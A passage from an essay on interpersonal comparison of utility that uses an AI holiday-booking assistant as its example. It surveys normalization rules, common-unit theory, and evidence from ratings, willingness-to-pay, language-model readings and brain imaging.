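The standard deviation measures how far a person's scores typically lie from their mean, and *k* is Ann's standard deviation divided by Bob's. This rule takes account of every option, so one extreme score matters less than under the 0-to-1 rule. It also discourages the common exaggeration of reporting every option as either wonderful or dreadful, because doing so raises a person's standard deviation and the rule then shrinks their scores. But a designer has to decide how much each option counts towards the mean, and we will count them all equally.

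The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains instead of adding their scores:

(Ann's score − Ann's fallback) × (Bob's score − Bob's fallback).

In 1950, Nash proposed choosing the option with the highest product of people's gains over their fallbacks. He meant it as a solution to bargaining, where the fallback is what each side gets if they fail to agree. The product needs no *k*, because tripling Bob's scores and his fallback triples the product for every option and so leaves the best option the same. The option with the highest product also has the highest sum of the logarithms of people's gains.

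The Nash product doesn't satisfy Harsanyi's assumption about the assistant's ranking. If each traveller's fallback is their worst destination, the mountains and the city both have a product of 0, while a coin toss between them gives each traveller an expected gain of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. The rule therefore favours the coin toss, which Diamond thought fairer. But someone has to choose the fallbacks, and a person with a worse fallback tends to get less. If the alternative to a shared holiday were staying at home, and Ann dreaded that far more than Bob did, the assistant could book the city because she had more to lose.

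### A cruise that nobody would take

With the three original destinations, all three rules lead the assistant to book the lake. The 0-to-1 rule sets *k* at 1, and the equal-variance rule sets it at 0.98. Both values are well within the range from 4/7 to 2 in which the lake wins. The lake's Nash product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the other two destinations have products of 0.

Now a travel company offers a cruise. Ann would hate it, and scores it −1.2 on her existing scale. Bob scores it 0, level with the mountains. Both travellers prefer the lake and the city to the cruise, so nobody would suggest booking it. Under the 0-to-1 rule, however, it changes the winner:

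| Destination | Ann, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lake | 0.818 | 0.7 | 1.518 |
| City | 0.545 | 1 | **1.545** |
| Cruise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann's range has grown from 1 to 2.2, so the rule shrinks all the gaps between her other scores. The gap between the lake and the city falls from 0.6 to 0.27. She gets a worse holiday because she would have hated an option that was never a serious candidate.

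The lake still wins under equal variance and the Nash product, but only narrowly. The next table uses each traveller's worst option as the fallback for the Nash product and includes only definite bookings.

| Rule | Lake | City | Booking | City wins if Ann scores the cruise below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-1 | 1.518 | **1.545** | City | −1.00 |
| Equal variance | **1.230** | 1.192 | Lake | −1.32 |
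| Nash product | **1.26** | 1.20 | Lake | −1.40 |

If Ann scored the cruise −1.5, all three rules would choose the city. Another weakness of the equal-variance rule is that duplicates matter. If the company listed the cruise twice, *k* would rise from 1.90 to 2.12 and the city would win. The 0-to-1 rule and the Nash product ignore duplicates. But if the assistant could book by lottery, the cruise would also change the outcome under the Nash product, from the lake for certain to a two-thirds chance of the lake and a one-third chance of the city.

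Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow had already noticed the problem with the 0-to-1 rule in 1951. The rule's sensitivity isn't always a defect, however. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce in which someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys under the first option and 1,000 under the second. The fifth has a fatal illness, which only the second option cures. With only two options, the 0-to-1 rule amounts to a majority vote because it gives each child's preference the same weight, so four extra toys outweigh the fifth child's life.

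Peitler and Schlag propose to fix this by adding options that aren't available but could have been, such as ones in which a different child dies. On a scale that runs from death to 1,001 toys, the extra toy is worth almost nothing, so the sick child's life determines the result. This gives the right answer by treating death as an equal loss for every child. That comparison between the children is very reasonable, but the designer made it by choosing which options to include.

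They show that an assistant can set the scale from the options on the menu or from all possible options. In either case, adding or removing an option makes no difference if it is "comparable" to the others, meaning that each person is indifferent between it and some gamble among the others. The cruise isn't comparable, because Ann likes it less than any gamble among the other destinations. If she had scored it 0.3, adding it would have made no difference under the 0-to-1 rule.

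Setting the scales by all possible options stops a travel company from influencing the booking by adding a bad cruise to its brochure, but someone still has to decide which options are possible. Hausman's example of the imaginative Ann, whose range ran from a private palace to torture, shows how much that decision can affect a person's scale. Peitler and Schlag criticize a related theory for not specifying the reference set, because a planner could choose one that justified the decision they wanted. An auditor of an assistant that uses the 0-to-1 rule should therefore ask for the list of options that set the scales, and test whether adding or removing bad ones changes the assistant's decision.

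The rule can also reverse an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. Forcing it to charge everyone $30 would reduce students' consumer surplus (what they would be willing to pay minus what they pay) by $7,500 and raise adults' by $18,750, so adding dollars favours the single price. But on a scale where 0 is buying nothing and 1 is getting the good free, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, while adults rise only from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, the 0-to-1 rule favours separate prices. Both answers require an assumption beyond the buyers' behaviour, since adding dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone and the 0-to-1 rule assumes that getting the good free matters equally to everyone.

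### A unit outside the utilities

In an interview, Arrow said of adding utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines quote the remark and try to say what that something could be. Their common unit can be a pound or a day of leave, but it needn't be a good at all. It can be any family of changes to the state of society, with one change for each amount *t*. Write φ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) for the state that results from applying the change of size *t* to state *x*. A change of size 0 must leave everything as it was, and a change of 2 followed by a change of 3 must have the same effect as a change of 5. People's utilities share this unit if, for every person and every feasible change,

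*u*(φ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*.

One can describe the changes without mentioning anyone's preferences, so Caradonna and Raines regard them as the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa couldn't find.

For a family of changes to serve as a unit for Ann, she must always prefer more of it to less, and adding the same amount to two states must never reverse her preference between them. Caradonna and Raines prove that each such family fits exactly one utility scale for her, apart from the choice of zero point, and that every scale has at least one family that fits it. Choosing a unit therefore fixes her scale. If the same family also serves as a unit for Bob, it fixes his scale too, and therefore the value of *k*.

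If the states in the holiday problem are lotteries over the three original destinations, a unit could be a shift of probability that both travellers welcome. The three shifts in the table each add 20 percentage points to the chance of the lake but take different amounts from the mountains and the city.

| Taken from the mountains | Taken from the city | Ann gains | Bob gains | *k* if these gains are equal | Booking |
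|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.5 | Mountains |
| 9 points | 11 points | 0.030 | 0.030 | 1 | Lake |
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 0.045 | 0.015 | 3 | City |

Each row describes a legitimate common unit, so the designer can book any of the three destinations and cite a unit that supports the choice.

### Testing whether a unit exists

Caradonna and Raines also give a test for whether a set of utility scales shares any unit. It uses each utility's gradient, the list of rates at which the utility rises as each feature of the state changes. If the gradients meet a mild regularity condition, the scales share a unit exactly when no weighted combination of the gradients equals zero at any state, where the weights sum to 1 and some may be negative. A shared unit rules out a zero combination because every utility rises at a rate of 1 along that unit. Any combination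 of the utilities with weights that sum to 1 therefore also rises at a rate of 1, so its gradient can't be zero.

Ann and Bob's scales pass the test whatever positive number multiplies Bob's, because their gradients point in unrelated directions, so no combination of them cancels out. If Bob had scored the lake 0.4 instead of 0.7, his preferences would have been exactly the reverse of Ann's. Any shift that pleased one would then have displeased the other, and no value of *k* would have given them a common unit.

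The test begins to constrain the scales when a third traveller joins. Suppose Carol scores the mountains 0, the lake 1 and the city 0.5. If Ann's and Bob's scales stay as they are, their common unit has to be a multiple of the shift in the table's middle row, which gives each of them 0.03. The same shift gives Carol 0.145, so she can share the unit only if the designer shrinks her scores to about a fifth of their size. Adding the three travellers' 0-to-1 scores therefore fails the test. For any number of travellers who all welcome the shift, choosing Bob's *k* relative to Ann fixes everyone else's. Under Harsanyi's theorem alone, the designer would have had to choose a separate weight for each of them.

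This is a real restriction, but I see no reason to think it reflects how strongly anyone wants anything. Carol's weight falls to a fifth because the shift moves probability towards her favourite destination. Accepting the result means believing that this shift benefits all three travellers equally, and nothing about their preferences suggests that it does.

A common unit can fail to exist in several ways. Two people with identical preferences can't share one if their utility scales differ by more than a shift, although a designer can fix this by giving them the same scale. The problem is more serious if there is a state from which no change would please everyone, because then no choice of scales will help. One pair of users with exactly opposed preferences is enough to cause this, and an AI that serves millions of people on a divisive question will probably have such a pair. The designer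 could restore a unit by adding something everybody wants, such as money, to the description of each state. Even then, if people's preferences are varied and don't fit together in a simple additive way, the equations for a common unit generally have no solution.

### Three rules as three units

Caradonna and Raines prove that, where a shared unit exists, the unweighted sum of utilities in that unit is the only rule that meets Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions, treats people anonymously, and compares their gains in utility but not their levels. In our terms, the choice of unit fixes *c*, and anonymity sets *w* to 1.

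They then apply the theorem to lotteries over money prizes, where everyone agrees that the largest prize is best and the smallest is worst. Three familiar rules turn out to be the same sum in different units:

| Change that counts as an equal gain for everyone | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| A fixed shift of probability between prizes that everyone welcomes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
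| A fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best | The 0-to-1 rule |
| An equal percentage increase in the chance of every prize except the worst | The Nash product, measured from the worst prize |

The 0-to-1 rule follows because the distance from the worst prize to the best now contains the same number of units for everyone. For the Nash product, suppose the chance of every prize except the worst rises by 1%. Everyone's expected gain over the worst prize also rises by 1%, so the logarithm of that gain rises by the same amount for everyone. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the gains.

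Caradonna and Raines show that if people's preferences are varied enough, these kinds of unit and their combinations are the only possibilities. This partly answers Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no reason to prefer gamble-based utilities to some other increasing function of them. Most other functions, such as the square of each person's utility, would leave the group without a common unit. But the result for the 0-to-1 rule requires everyone to have the same best and worst prize. Ann, Bob and Carol each have a different favourite destination, so their 0-to-1 scores could fail the test.

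### How far this answers Robbins

Caradonna and Raines weaken the reading of the objection on which interpersonal comparisons are meaningless. "Bob's gain is three times Ann's" has a definite meaning once someone specifies the unit, and people's preferences can show that a proposed set of scales has no common unit. More preference data can therefore help rule out scales, but it gives no basis for choosing among those that remain or for saying which of two people gets more satisfaction.

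Their example of tax reform shows both what preferences can rule out and what they leave to the designer. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. One common method converts each household's utility into money at fixed reference prices and adds the results. It favours taxing the second good, which gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 1.55 for the first. But these money utilities fail the test, and no common unit could justify adding them.

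The households do share another unit, the same percentage more of every good. In that unit the loss is 0.65 for a tax on the first good and 0.88 for a tax on the second, so the recommendation reverses. The richest household spends most of its income on the first good, and its losses now count for less. A pound lost by a household with an income of 2 counts for half as much as a pound lost by one with an income of 1, because it is half as large a percentage of income.

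That is very close to the premise of the argument for redistribution that Robbins criticized in 1932. The households' purchases are consistent with it, but they don't show that 1% more of everything benefits a rich household and a poor one equally. A government that uses this unit is assuming that it does, and by the standard Robbins set in 1938, it should state that assumption.

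## Evidence from words, payments and brain signals

Records of what Ann and Bob do when travelling alone cannot reveal the conversion rate *c*. But people also say how they feel, name prices for what they want, and show measurable changes in their faces, hearts and brains when they get it. On the unknowability reading, none of this can reveal whose satisfaction is greater. Researchers have collected a fair amount of such evidence, and some of it bears on *c*, though less directly than they tend to suggest. We still assume that the assistant compares satisfaction, and we point out where a source measures something else.

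### A signal and its amplification

Any signal of satisfaction, from a smile to a bid at an auction, depends on two things:

signal = amplification × satisfaction.

A person's amplification is the amount of signal they produce per unit of satisfaction. Effusive people, for example, have a high amplification for words. Differences in amplification are a problem only when we compare people. Signals also contain noise and may level off at high satisfaction, but researchers can study those problems one person at a time.

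Let *r* be the signal for one unit on Bob's scale divided by the signal for one unit on Ann's, and let ρ be Bob's amplification divided by Ann's. Then

*c* = *r* / ρ.

Suppose Ann looks as pleased to get the mountains instead of the city as Bob looks to get the reverse. The gap between the mountains and the city is one unit on each person's own scale, so *r* is 1. If Ann and Bob are equally expressive, *c* is also 1, and an assistant with a moral weight *w* of 1 should book the lake. If Bob is three times as expressive as Ann, *c* is a third, and the assistant should book the mountains.

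The bridge assumption, that equal signals mean equal amounts in different people, sets ρ to 1. As List showed, further readings can't confirm it. But a weaker assumption is enough for the assistant. The lake wins whenever the effective weight *k* is between 4/7 and 2, so if *r* and *w* are both 1, Bob only has to be between half and 1.75 times as expressive as Ann. We could have good reasons to believe that without knowing the exact ratio.

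Watching Bob's face for another year would make *r* more precise but leave ρ as uncertain as before. A different kind of signal has its own ρ, so it might help more.

### Ratings

The easiest evidence to collect is a numerical rating. The assistant could ask both travellers how happy each destination would make them, from 1 to 10. Even if we assume for now that they answer honestly, their ratings depend on how they use the scale as well as on how they feel.

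Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2016), in *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, showed 30 volunteers sums of money between 0 and 10,000 yen, one of which they might win in a draw. On some trials the volunteers rated how happy the sum made them from 1 to 9, and on others they could name any whole number from zero upwards. Reported happiness rose in a straight line with the money on the open-ended scale, but rose quickly and then flattened on the 1-to-9 scale. A designer would conclude from the open-ended answers that the second 5,000 yen adds as much happiness as the first, and from the 1-to-9 answers that it adds less, although the people and the rewards were the same. So a change of format can alter even the relative sizes of the differences in happiness that one person reports.

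The experiment doesn't show which format came closer to what people felt, though Tanaka and colleagues call the higher ratings on the bounded scale overstatement. The study also can't show how much people differ from each other, because the researchers first rescaled everyone's answers to fill the same range. They had to rescale them somehow, since one volunteer's 50 might mean the same as another's 5,000. But their rescaling is the 0-to-1 rule in another form, and it removes any difference between someone who gets a lot out of 10,000 yen and someone who gets little.

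Survey researchers have a method for correcting differences in scale use, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same short descriptions of fictional people as well as their own situation. Suppose Ann and Bob answer like this:

| | Ann's rating | Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller has a pleasant, uneventful day | 4 | 5 |
| A traveller has the best day of a long-awaited trip | 10 | 8 |
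| My least favourite destination | 3 | 4 |
| My favourite destination | 9 | 8 |

On the raw ratings, Ann has 6 points at stake and Bob has 4, which makes *c* 0.67. But Ann rated the two fictional days 6 points apart, and Bob rated them 3 points apart, so each of Bob's points seems to represent twice as large a difference as one of Ann's. His 4 points become 8 on Ann's scale, which raises *c* to 1.33. On the corrected ratings, Bob gains more than Ann, but the booking stays the same because the lake wins at both values of *c*.

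The method assumes that people rate themselves as they rate the travellers in the stories, and that Ann and Bob imagine the same amount of satisfaction in those travellers. The second assumption applies the bridge assumption to a fictional person. If Bob feels everything three times as strongly as Ann and imagines that other people are like him, he will give the travellers and himself the same ratings that Ann would have given, so the corrected ratings will show no difference between them. Vignettes can therefore reveal that Bob uses numbers differently from Ann, but not that he feels more.

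Another way to calibrate people's ratings is to have them rate something they can all inspect. Tanaka and colleagues had their volunteers rate the size of the white area in a black-and-white mosaic on the same two scales. Ratings were again higher on the bounded scale, which suggests that some habits with numbers carry over from rating area to rating happiness. But on the open-ended scale, ratings of the white area flattened as it grew, while ratings of happiness did not. Either people use numbers differently for the two things, or happiness about money grows more evenly than perceived area. A designer who used Bob's mosaic ratings to correct his happiness ratings would have to decide which explanation is right.

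### A language model as the reader

Ratings leave out most of what people say. A designer could instead have a language model estimate from Ann's and Bob's messages how much each of them cares. The model could take into account that Bob comes from a family in which "not bad" is high praise, or that he cancelled his last two holidays to look after a relative. It could also apply the same standard to millions of users' messages, which no panel of human readers could do.

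This may improve the estimate of *r*, and context can correct some differences in how people talk. But if two people write the same words in the same circumstances, the model gives them the same score whatever they feel, so it has applied the bridge assumption. The model also learned what words convey from human writing. If its scores match human readers' judgments, that shows it has learned their conventions, but the readers may be wrong.

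The designer might tell the model to allow for each person's style. If Ann writes "amazing" about sandwiches, the model should discount her "amazing" about the mountains. That works if Ann exaggerates, but if she enjoys sandwiches that much, it gives her feelings about the mountains too little weight. Dividing people's words by their usual enthusiasm is a normalization rule, and like the others, it discounts strong feelings as if they were only strong language. To tell whether Ann feels more or only exaggerates, the assistant needs evidence besides what she writes.

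### What people would pay

Economists usually measure preferences with money when people could exaggerate them in words without consequence. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) applies this approach to training language models, where the data typically record only which of two answers an annotator preferred.

Whitfill and Slocum start with a choice between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves the style of the answers to two others. The data show two wins for B and one for A. If the medical correction is worth 100 to the developer and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is much better. But if the correction were also worth 0.2, B would be better, and the data would be the same. An algorithm that uses only the data has to choose the same model in both cases, so it chooses wrongly in one of them. They prove more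 generally that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons, however many it has, can find the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models.

Trade-offs of this kind occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimization, the model ended up fitting 27% of them worse than at the start. Counting how often people choose each answer doesn't help much, because almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so both choices fall on the flat part of the response curve.

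Their repair is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The developer fits the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the payment as closely as possible, then trains the language model to maximise the average score. With enough payments to cover every prompt and every pair of answers, this always finds the most preferred model. The proof assumes that a further dollar is worth the same to the person however many they have already spent, which seems fine for the small sums involved.

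Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people, who took about 6–10% longer on each one than on a plain choice. A reward fitted to the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one fitted to choices alone. So the amounts contain information that the choices don't, even though nobody had to pay them.

All of this concerns one person. Whitfill and Slocum say that the preference in their theorem is the developer's, so they face no aggregation problem. But five people made the judgments in their dataset. They divide each person's payments by that person's standard deviation and report that the pooled payments then have a single peak and thin tails, which they take as a sign that pooling causes no trouble. This is a weak test, because if one of the five cared ten times as much as the rest about everything, the division would remove that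 difference and the graph would look the same. Removing it does no harm if all five are estimating what matters to the developer. But if they were customers with different amounts at stake, the developer would be applying the equal-variance rule to them.

Leaving the payments as they are doesn't solve the problem either. The most that someone will pay for a small gain is

payment = satisfaction gained / satisfaction from one pound.

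A person's amplification is therefore high when a pound matters little to them, which is why measuring preferences by payments favours the rich. In the earlier example, Ann would give up £300 to have the mountains instead of the city, and Bob would give up £900 for the reverse. If Bob earns three times as much as Ann, and the value of a pound is inversely proportional to income, the two gains are equal. In pounds, *r* is 3, but ρ is also 3, so *c* is 1. An assistant that adds pounds sets *k* to 3 and books the city, and it will keep doing so for as long as Bob has more money.

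A designer could give everyone the same number of tokens to spend on the system's decisions, so nobody could win by being rich. But someone with a lot at stake in every decision would have no more tokens than someone who hardly cared about any of them. Giving everyone equal tokens is therefore a normalization rule too.

Payments do simplify the problem, though. The designer only needs to know how much a pound matters to Bob relative to Ann, rather than how Bob's gain compares with Ann's for every destination. That one number converts all his payments into her units, but Robbins thought economists could not supply it.

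### Twice the signal per yen

Ratings and payments both miss a difference in satisfaction that runs through a person's whole life, because they measure each experience against the rest of that life. Suppose Bob gets three times as much satisfaction as Ann from everything. He offers the same sums as he would if his satisfaction matched hers, because anything else he could buy with the money also gives him three times as much. If he learned the word "wonderful" from his own best days, he doesn't use it any more often either. A physical response, such as a change in heart rate or brain activity, may still reflect the difference.

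Matsumori, Iijima and colleagues (2021) tried to use such a response to compare people directly. They measured participants' brain activity during gambling tasks and found a region in the middle of the frontal lobe whose activity followed changes in expected utility, in the economist's sense of what explains choices between gambles. For the same amount of money, the activity was greater in participants from lower-income households. They then asked "impartial spectators", people who had no stake in the matter and met certain conditions, how much pleasure the money gave each income group. The ratio of the groups' brain signals agreed with the ratio in the spectators' estimates.

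Kaosu Matsumori's grant report for the 2021 fiscal year, *Interpersonal Comparison of Utility by Functional Brain Imaging* (in Japanese), adds that the spectators judged that a yen gave about twice as much utility to people at or below the median household income as to people above it. A Bayesian analysis found that the two measures agreed. According to the grant's final summary, the project then distributed real money based on the utilities it had measured. The summary describes this as the first use of a scientific method of interpersonal comparison in a distribution problem.

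If we score people in yen and accept the bridge assumption, this makes *c* about 2 for a poorer participant relative to a richer one. This puts a number on the premise of the argument for redistribution that Robbins attacked in 1932. Robbins would have objected that a brain scanner of this kind detects changes in the oxygen carried by blood, so it tests blood rather than satisfaction. The size of the change depends on a person's blood vessels as well as their neurons. Someone used to small sums might also respond more to a given sum because it stands out, without enjoying it more.

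The spectators' agreement is some evidence against these doubts. If poorer participants' brains merely produced twice the signal for the same pleasure, it would be a coincidence that the spectators also arrived at a ratio of two. But the spectators had presumably heard that money matters more to people who have little of it. If that belief were wrong, they would all have made the same mistake, and the match would not be evidence about pleasure. A single ratio is also easy to match by luck. The evidence would be stronger if brain signals and spectators' judgments agreed across many comparisons, for instance between hungry and well-fed people offered a meal.

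Matsumori's report calls the method an extension of the human senses. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot, and later trusted them over touch, so matching human judgment is a reasonable starting point. But while we can put two thermometers in the same water and compare their readings, nobody can give Ann and Bob the same pleasure and check that the scanner shows the same reading for both.

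The ratio also compares the averages of two groups. It may be the best available guess about two strangers when we know only their incomes, but a rich Bob could still care more about a yen than a poor Ann does.

### An observer's common scale

Other researchers have scanned the people who make the comparisons. William Haseltine's *How Your Brain Makes Utilitarian Decisions* describes an experiment in which participants learned the tastes of two other people by watching them choose, and then divided two goods, A and B, between them. In one choice, participants could give the first person one A and the second five Bs, or the first five As and the second one B. They had no instructions about how to choose and no incentive to favour either option. To maximise total utility, they had to favour whichever person had the stronger preference.

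People were able to put two strangers' preferences on one scale, and scientists found traces of that scale in their brains. A pattern of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that also responds to rewards, represented the strength of other people's preferences, and the same code represented the total for the two people.

The experiment doesn't show whether the observers' scale was correct. The observers had learned about the two people only from their choices, which don't determine *c*, so they must have supplied it themselves, perhaps by assuming that two people who choose equally consistently care equally. Brain scans can show that an observer is using a bridge assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do our brains make us utilitarians* adds that even if we have a neural scale for comparing everything, its results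 need not be morally right.

### Wanting money and enjoying it

Japan is funding a much larger attempt through its Moonshot programme, which supports research towards distant national goals. Goal 9 is to increase people's peace of mind and vitality by 2050. In a July review, the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) describes the programme as unique in the world for developing technology that makes the mind visible and changes its state, guided by objective indicators from the brain and body. One of the futures the Cabinet Office imagines is a society in which people can safely share all their information, including what is in their minds.

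In one of the programme's projects, Kenji Matsumoto's team at Tamagawa University and elsewhere plans to develop brain indicators of happiness that can be compared between people and added up across a society, according to *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison*, a project page from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The team hopes to use the indicators first to evaluate transport policies in "smart cities", and hopes by 2032 to read pleasure and aspiration from brain activity "like body temperature". JST accepts in its 2023 progress report that behaviour alone can't provide a comparison between people.

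By 2025 the team had applied its methods to scans of several thousand people, using data from ABCD, a large American study of adolescents. According to Matsumoto's report for the 2024 fiscal year, the researchers took brain activity while a participant was preparing to act as a measure of desire for money, and activity when the result appeared as a measure of pleasure. Participants of lower socioeconomic status showed more pleasure and less desire. JST's 2025 progress report presents the findings as a challenge to cost-benefit analysis, which assumes that a yen is worth the same to everyone.

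The two measures give opposite results. When scores are in money, *c* for a poorer participant relative to a richer one is above 1 if the designer compares pleasure and below 1 if the designer compares desire. Confusing satisfaction with desiredness, as Pigou complained people did, would therefore change which group the system favours. The labels "pleasure" and "desire" also need defending. Matsumoto reports that the result ran against the usual hypothesis in social science and that discussions with philosophers supported the team's interpretation. That interpretation may be right, but the direction of the comparison still depends on an argument about what "pleasure" refers to, which more scans won't settle.

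MIT News reports on another study of status and reward, in which the neuroscientist Alexandra Decker and colleagues examined the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds strongly to rewards, in more than 100 adolescents. The striatum responded less to reward in participants of lower status. This fits the Japanese finding about desire but seems to conflict with the one about pleasure, though the studies needn't contradict each other, since they looked at different moments in different tasks. Still, a designer who compared people by "the brain's response to reward" could find support for a *c* above or below 1.

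Research on single individuals can help researchers choose between signals. If one signal rises whenever Bob reports enjoying something more, and another rises when he is merely keen to get it, the first is the better measure of his satisfaction. Using that measure to compare Bob with Ann still requires the bridge assumption.

Matsumoto's team has made its indicator more accurate. A weighted sum of activity across many brain regions now predicts "pleasure" with a correlation of about 0.8. But if the "pleasure" values have no unit common to different people, an indicator that predicts them perfectly won't have one either. The team also used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, on about 40 healthy people. The results again suggested that the same amount of money brings more pleasure to people with lower incomes.

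An AI system can't put its users in a scanner, so signals that are easier to collect may matter more. The team has designed an online task that records choices and response times and uses a webcam to estimate facial expression and heart rate. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the team had not run the full pilot, but it planned to begin small trials in schools the following year.

### The same stimulus and different pain

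Pain allows a stricter test, because researchers can apply the same stimulus to everyone and check whether brain activity predicts who will report more pain. Hoeppli and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, did this with 101 healthy adolescents and adults. Participants' pain ratings varied widely. Brain activity clearly followed small changes in stimulus strength within each person, but the researchers detected no activity that corresponded to the differences in ratings between people. They concluded that scans may not be a useful way to infer how much pain someone would report.

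The researchers trust the ratings more than the scans, partly because people's reports of small changes in the stimulus were consistent with their overall sensitivity. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone who simply uses bigger numbers will report both more pain and bigger changes in pain. The results would also make sense if the participants felt similar pain and differed mainly in how they used the scale. When the ratings and scans disagree, nobody can tell from the data which is wrong.

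A larger study did find agreement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets with 1,046 people and found correlations between brain responses and pain sensitivity. These held up across datasets for laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pressure. The brain responses were more closely related to pain sensitivity than to touch sensitivity.

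Both studies may be right. A single statistical test on 101 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. With 1,046 people, the same test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues' result is the best evidence here against a strict version of the unknowability reading. It is not obvious how a habit of choosing high numbers on a questionnaire could increase the brain's response to a laser. If people who report more pain also show a stronger response, the most likely explanation is that some of them feel more pain. There are other possible explanations. For example, anxious people might both focus more on the laser and give higher ratings, but then they may well be suffering more too.

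That still falls far short of giving a *c* for two particular people. If the correlation were as high as 0.5, brain responses would account for only a quarter of the variation in ratings. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity seem to have the same limitation. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* averaged each participant's ratings and brain responses over many trials before comparing people, and found that the relationship between the two was reliable within a person but inconsistent from one person to another. An assistant could be much more confident using such a signal to learn which treatment hurts Bob less than using it to decide whether Bob or Ann should get the last painkiller.

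### The case from shared biology

The simpler view is that people with similar bodies have similar feelings in similar situations. If Bob felt everything three times as strongly as Ann but his physical responses were no larger than hers, his heart, his pupils and the relevant parts of his brain would all have to respond a third as much as Ann's to a feeling of the same strength. Nothing known about human bodies suggests why they should.

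One contributor to *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?*, an online discussion, compares the problem of comparing people's desires with the problem of other minds. Because other people are built as we are, we believe that they have inner lives. By the same reasoning, two people with similar behaviour and brain activity are unlikely to differ enormously in how much they want things.

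The contributor also shows that one shared anchor is enough to connect the whole of two people's scales. Suppose Ann and Bob want some basic thing equally, such as a drink after a day without water. If Ann wants the mountains twice as much as the drink, and Bob wants the city four times as much as the drink, then Bob's desire for the city is twice as strong as Ann's for the mountains. The arithmetic is the same as for List's reference states, but here the equality is a factual hypothesis about human beings rather than a moral stipulation.

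The result depends on the anchor. If we had assumed the two holidays mattered equally, we would have concluded that Ann wants the drink twice as much as Bob does. Thirst is a better anchor than holidays because the mechanism behind it is old and much the same in everyone, whereas a taste for cities depends on a person's history. A careful designer would try several such anchors, including hunger, lack of sleep and relief from pain, and check how much *c* varies between them.

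If the designer is comparing feelings, the bridge assumption is true at least for identical brains. Anyone who thinks that feelings depend on the brain has to accept that two identical brains in identical states produce the same feelings.

The argument from biology is limited because real brains aren't identical. Some people are born unable to feel pain at all, so large differences are possible. Similar structure makes a thousandfold difference, like the one Jevons imagined, very hard to believe, but it gives little reason to doubt a difference of one and a half times, which may be enough to change the choice between the lake and the city. The contributor was also considering other animals and artificial minds. The less a creature resembles us in structure, the less we can learn about it from this argument.

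### How far evidence narrows *c*

For satisfaction, the evidence supports a range of values for *c*. The width of that range depends less on the amount of data than on whether the signals could all be wrong in the same way.

Suppose the assistant has several signals, such as facial expression, heart rate and brain activity, and that each of them, taken at face value, makes *c* equal to 1. Suppose too that each signal's ρ could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. (More exactly, the logarithm of ρ has a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of ln 2, and the designer had no view about *c* beforehand.) With *w* set to 1, we can calculate the probability that the lake is the right booking:

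| Number of signals | Errors independent | Half the variance of each error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 4 | 92% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 79% |

In the middle column, each new signal helps because the signals' errors are unrelated. If Bob has an expressive face, that doesn't make his heart any more likely to react strongly. In the last column, all the signals share part of their error, for example because Bob's body tends to react strongly to everything. More signals can't average that part away, so the probability never exceeds 79%.

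Which column the assistant is in can't be determined from the signals alone, because they would agree just as well if they all overstated Bob's satisfaction by the same factor as if none did. The designer has to estimate the shared error from what is known about how bodies and languages work. Ratings, words and payments probably share a lot of it, since all three cancel out a difference that runs through a person's whole life. Adding a physical signal should therefore help more than adding another questionnaire.

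So the unknowability reading is correct that no observation will reveal an exact *c*, but it is wrong if it means that all guesses are equally good. A rough range is often enough. An assistant choosing between treating Bob's severe burns and Ann's stubbed toe can be wrong about ρ by a factor of ten and still choose correctly. But if *c* could be anything between 0.5 and 3, the holiday choice could be any of the three destinations.

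Someone who holds the meaninglessness reading can accept all these measurements and still deny that they estimate anything. To them, setting ρ to 1 is a definition, much like Hutchison's proposal in 1938, and the range expresses uncertainty about a convention. The assistant would make the same bookings either way, and the disagreement would show only if someone asked whether a booking had been a mistake.

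## The value choice that measurement leaves

Suppose somebody built the instrument that Robbins thought impossible. It detects satisfaction and strength of desire in any creature that has them and gives the exact conversion rate *c*, and nobody disputes the results. The designer of the holiday assistant would still have to make several decisions, each of which could change the booking.

### One set of measurements, three bookings

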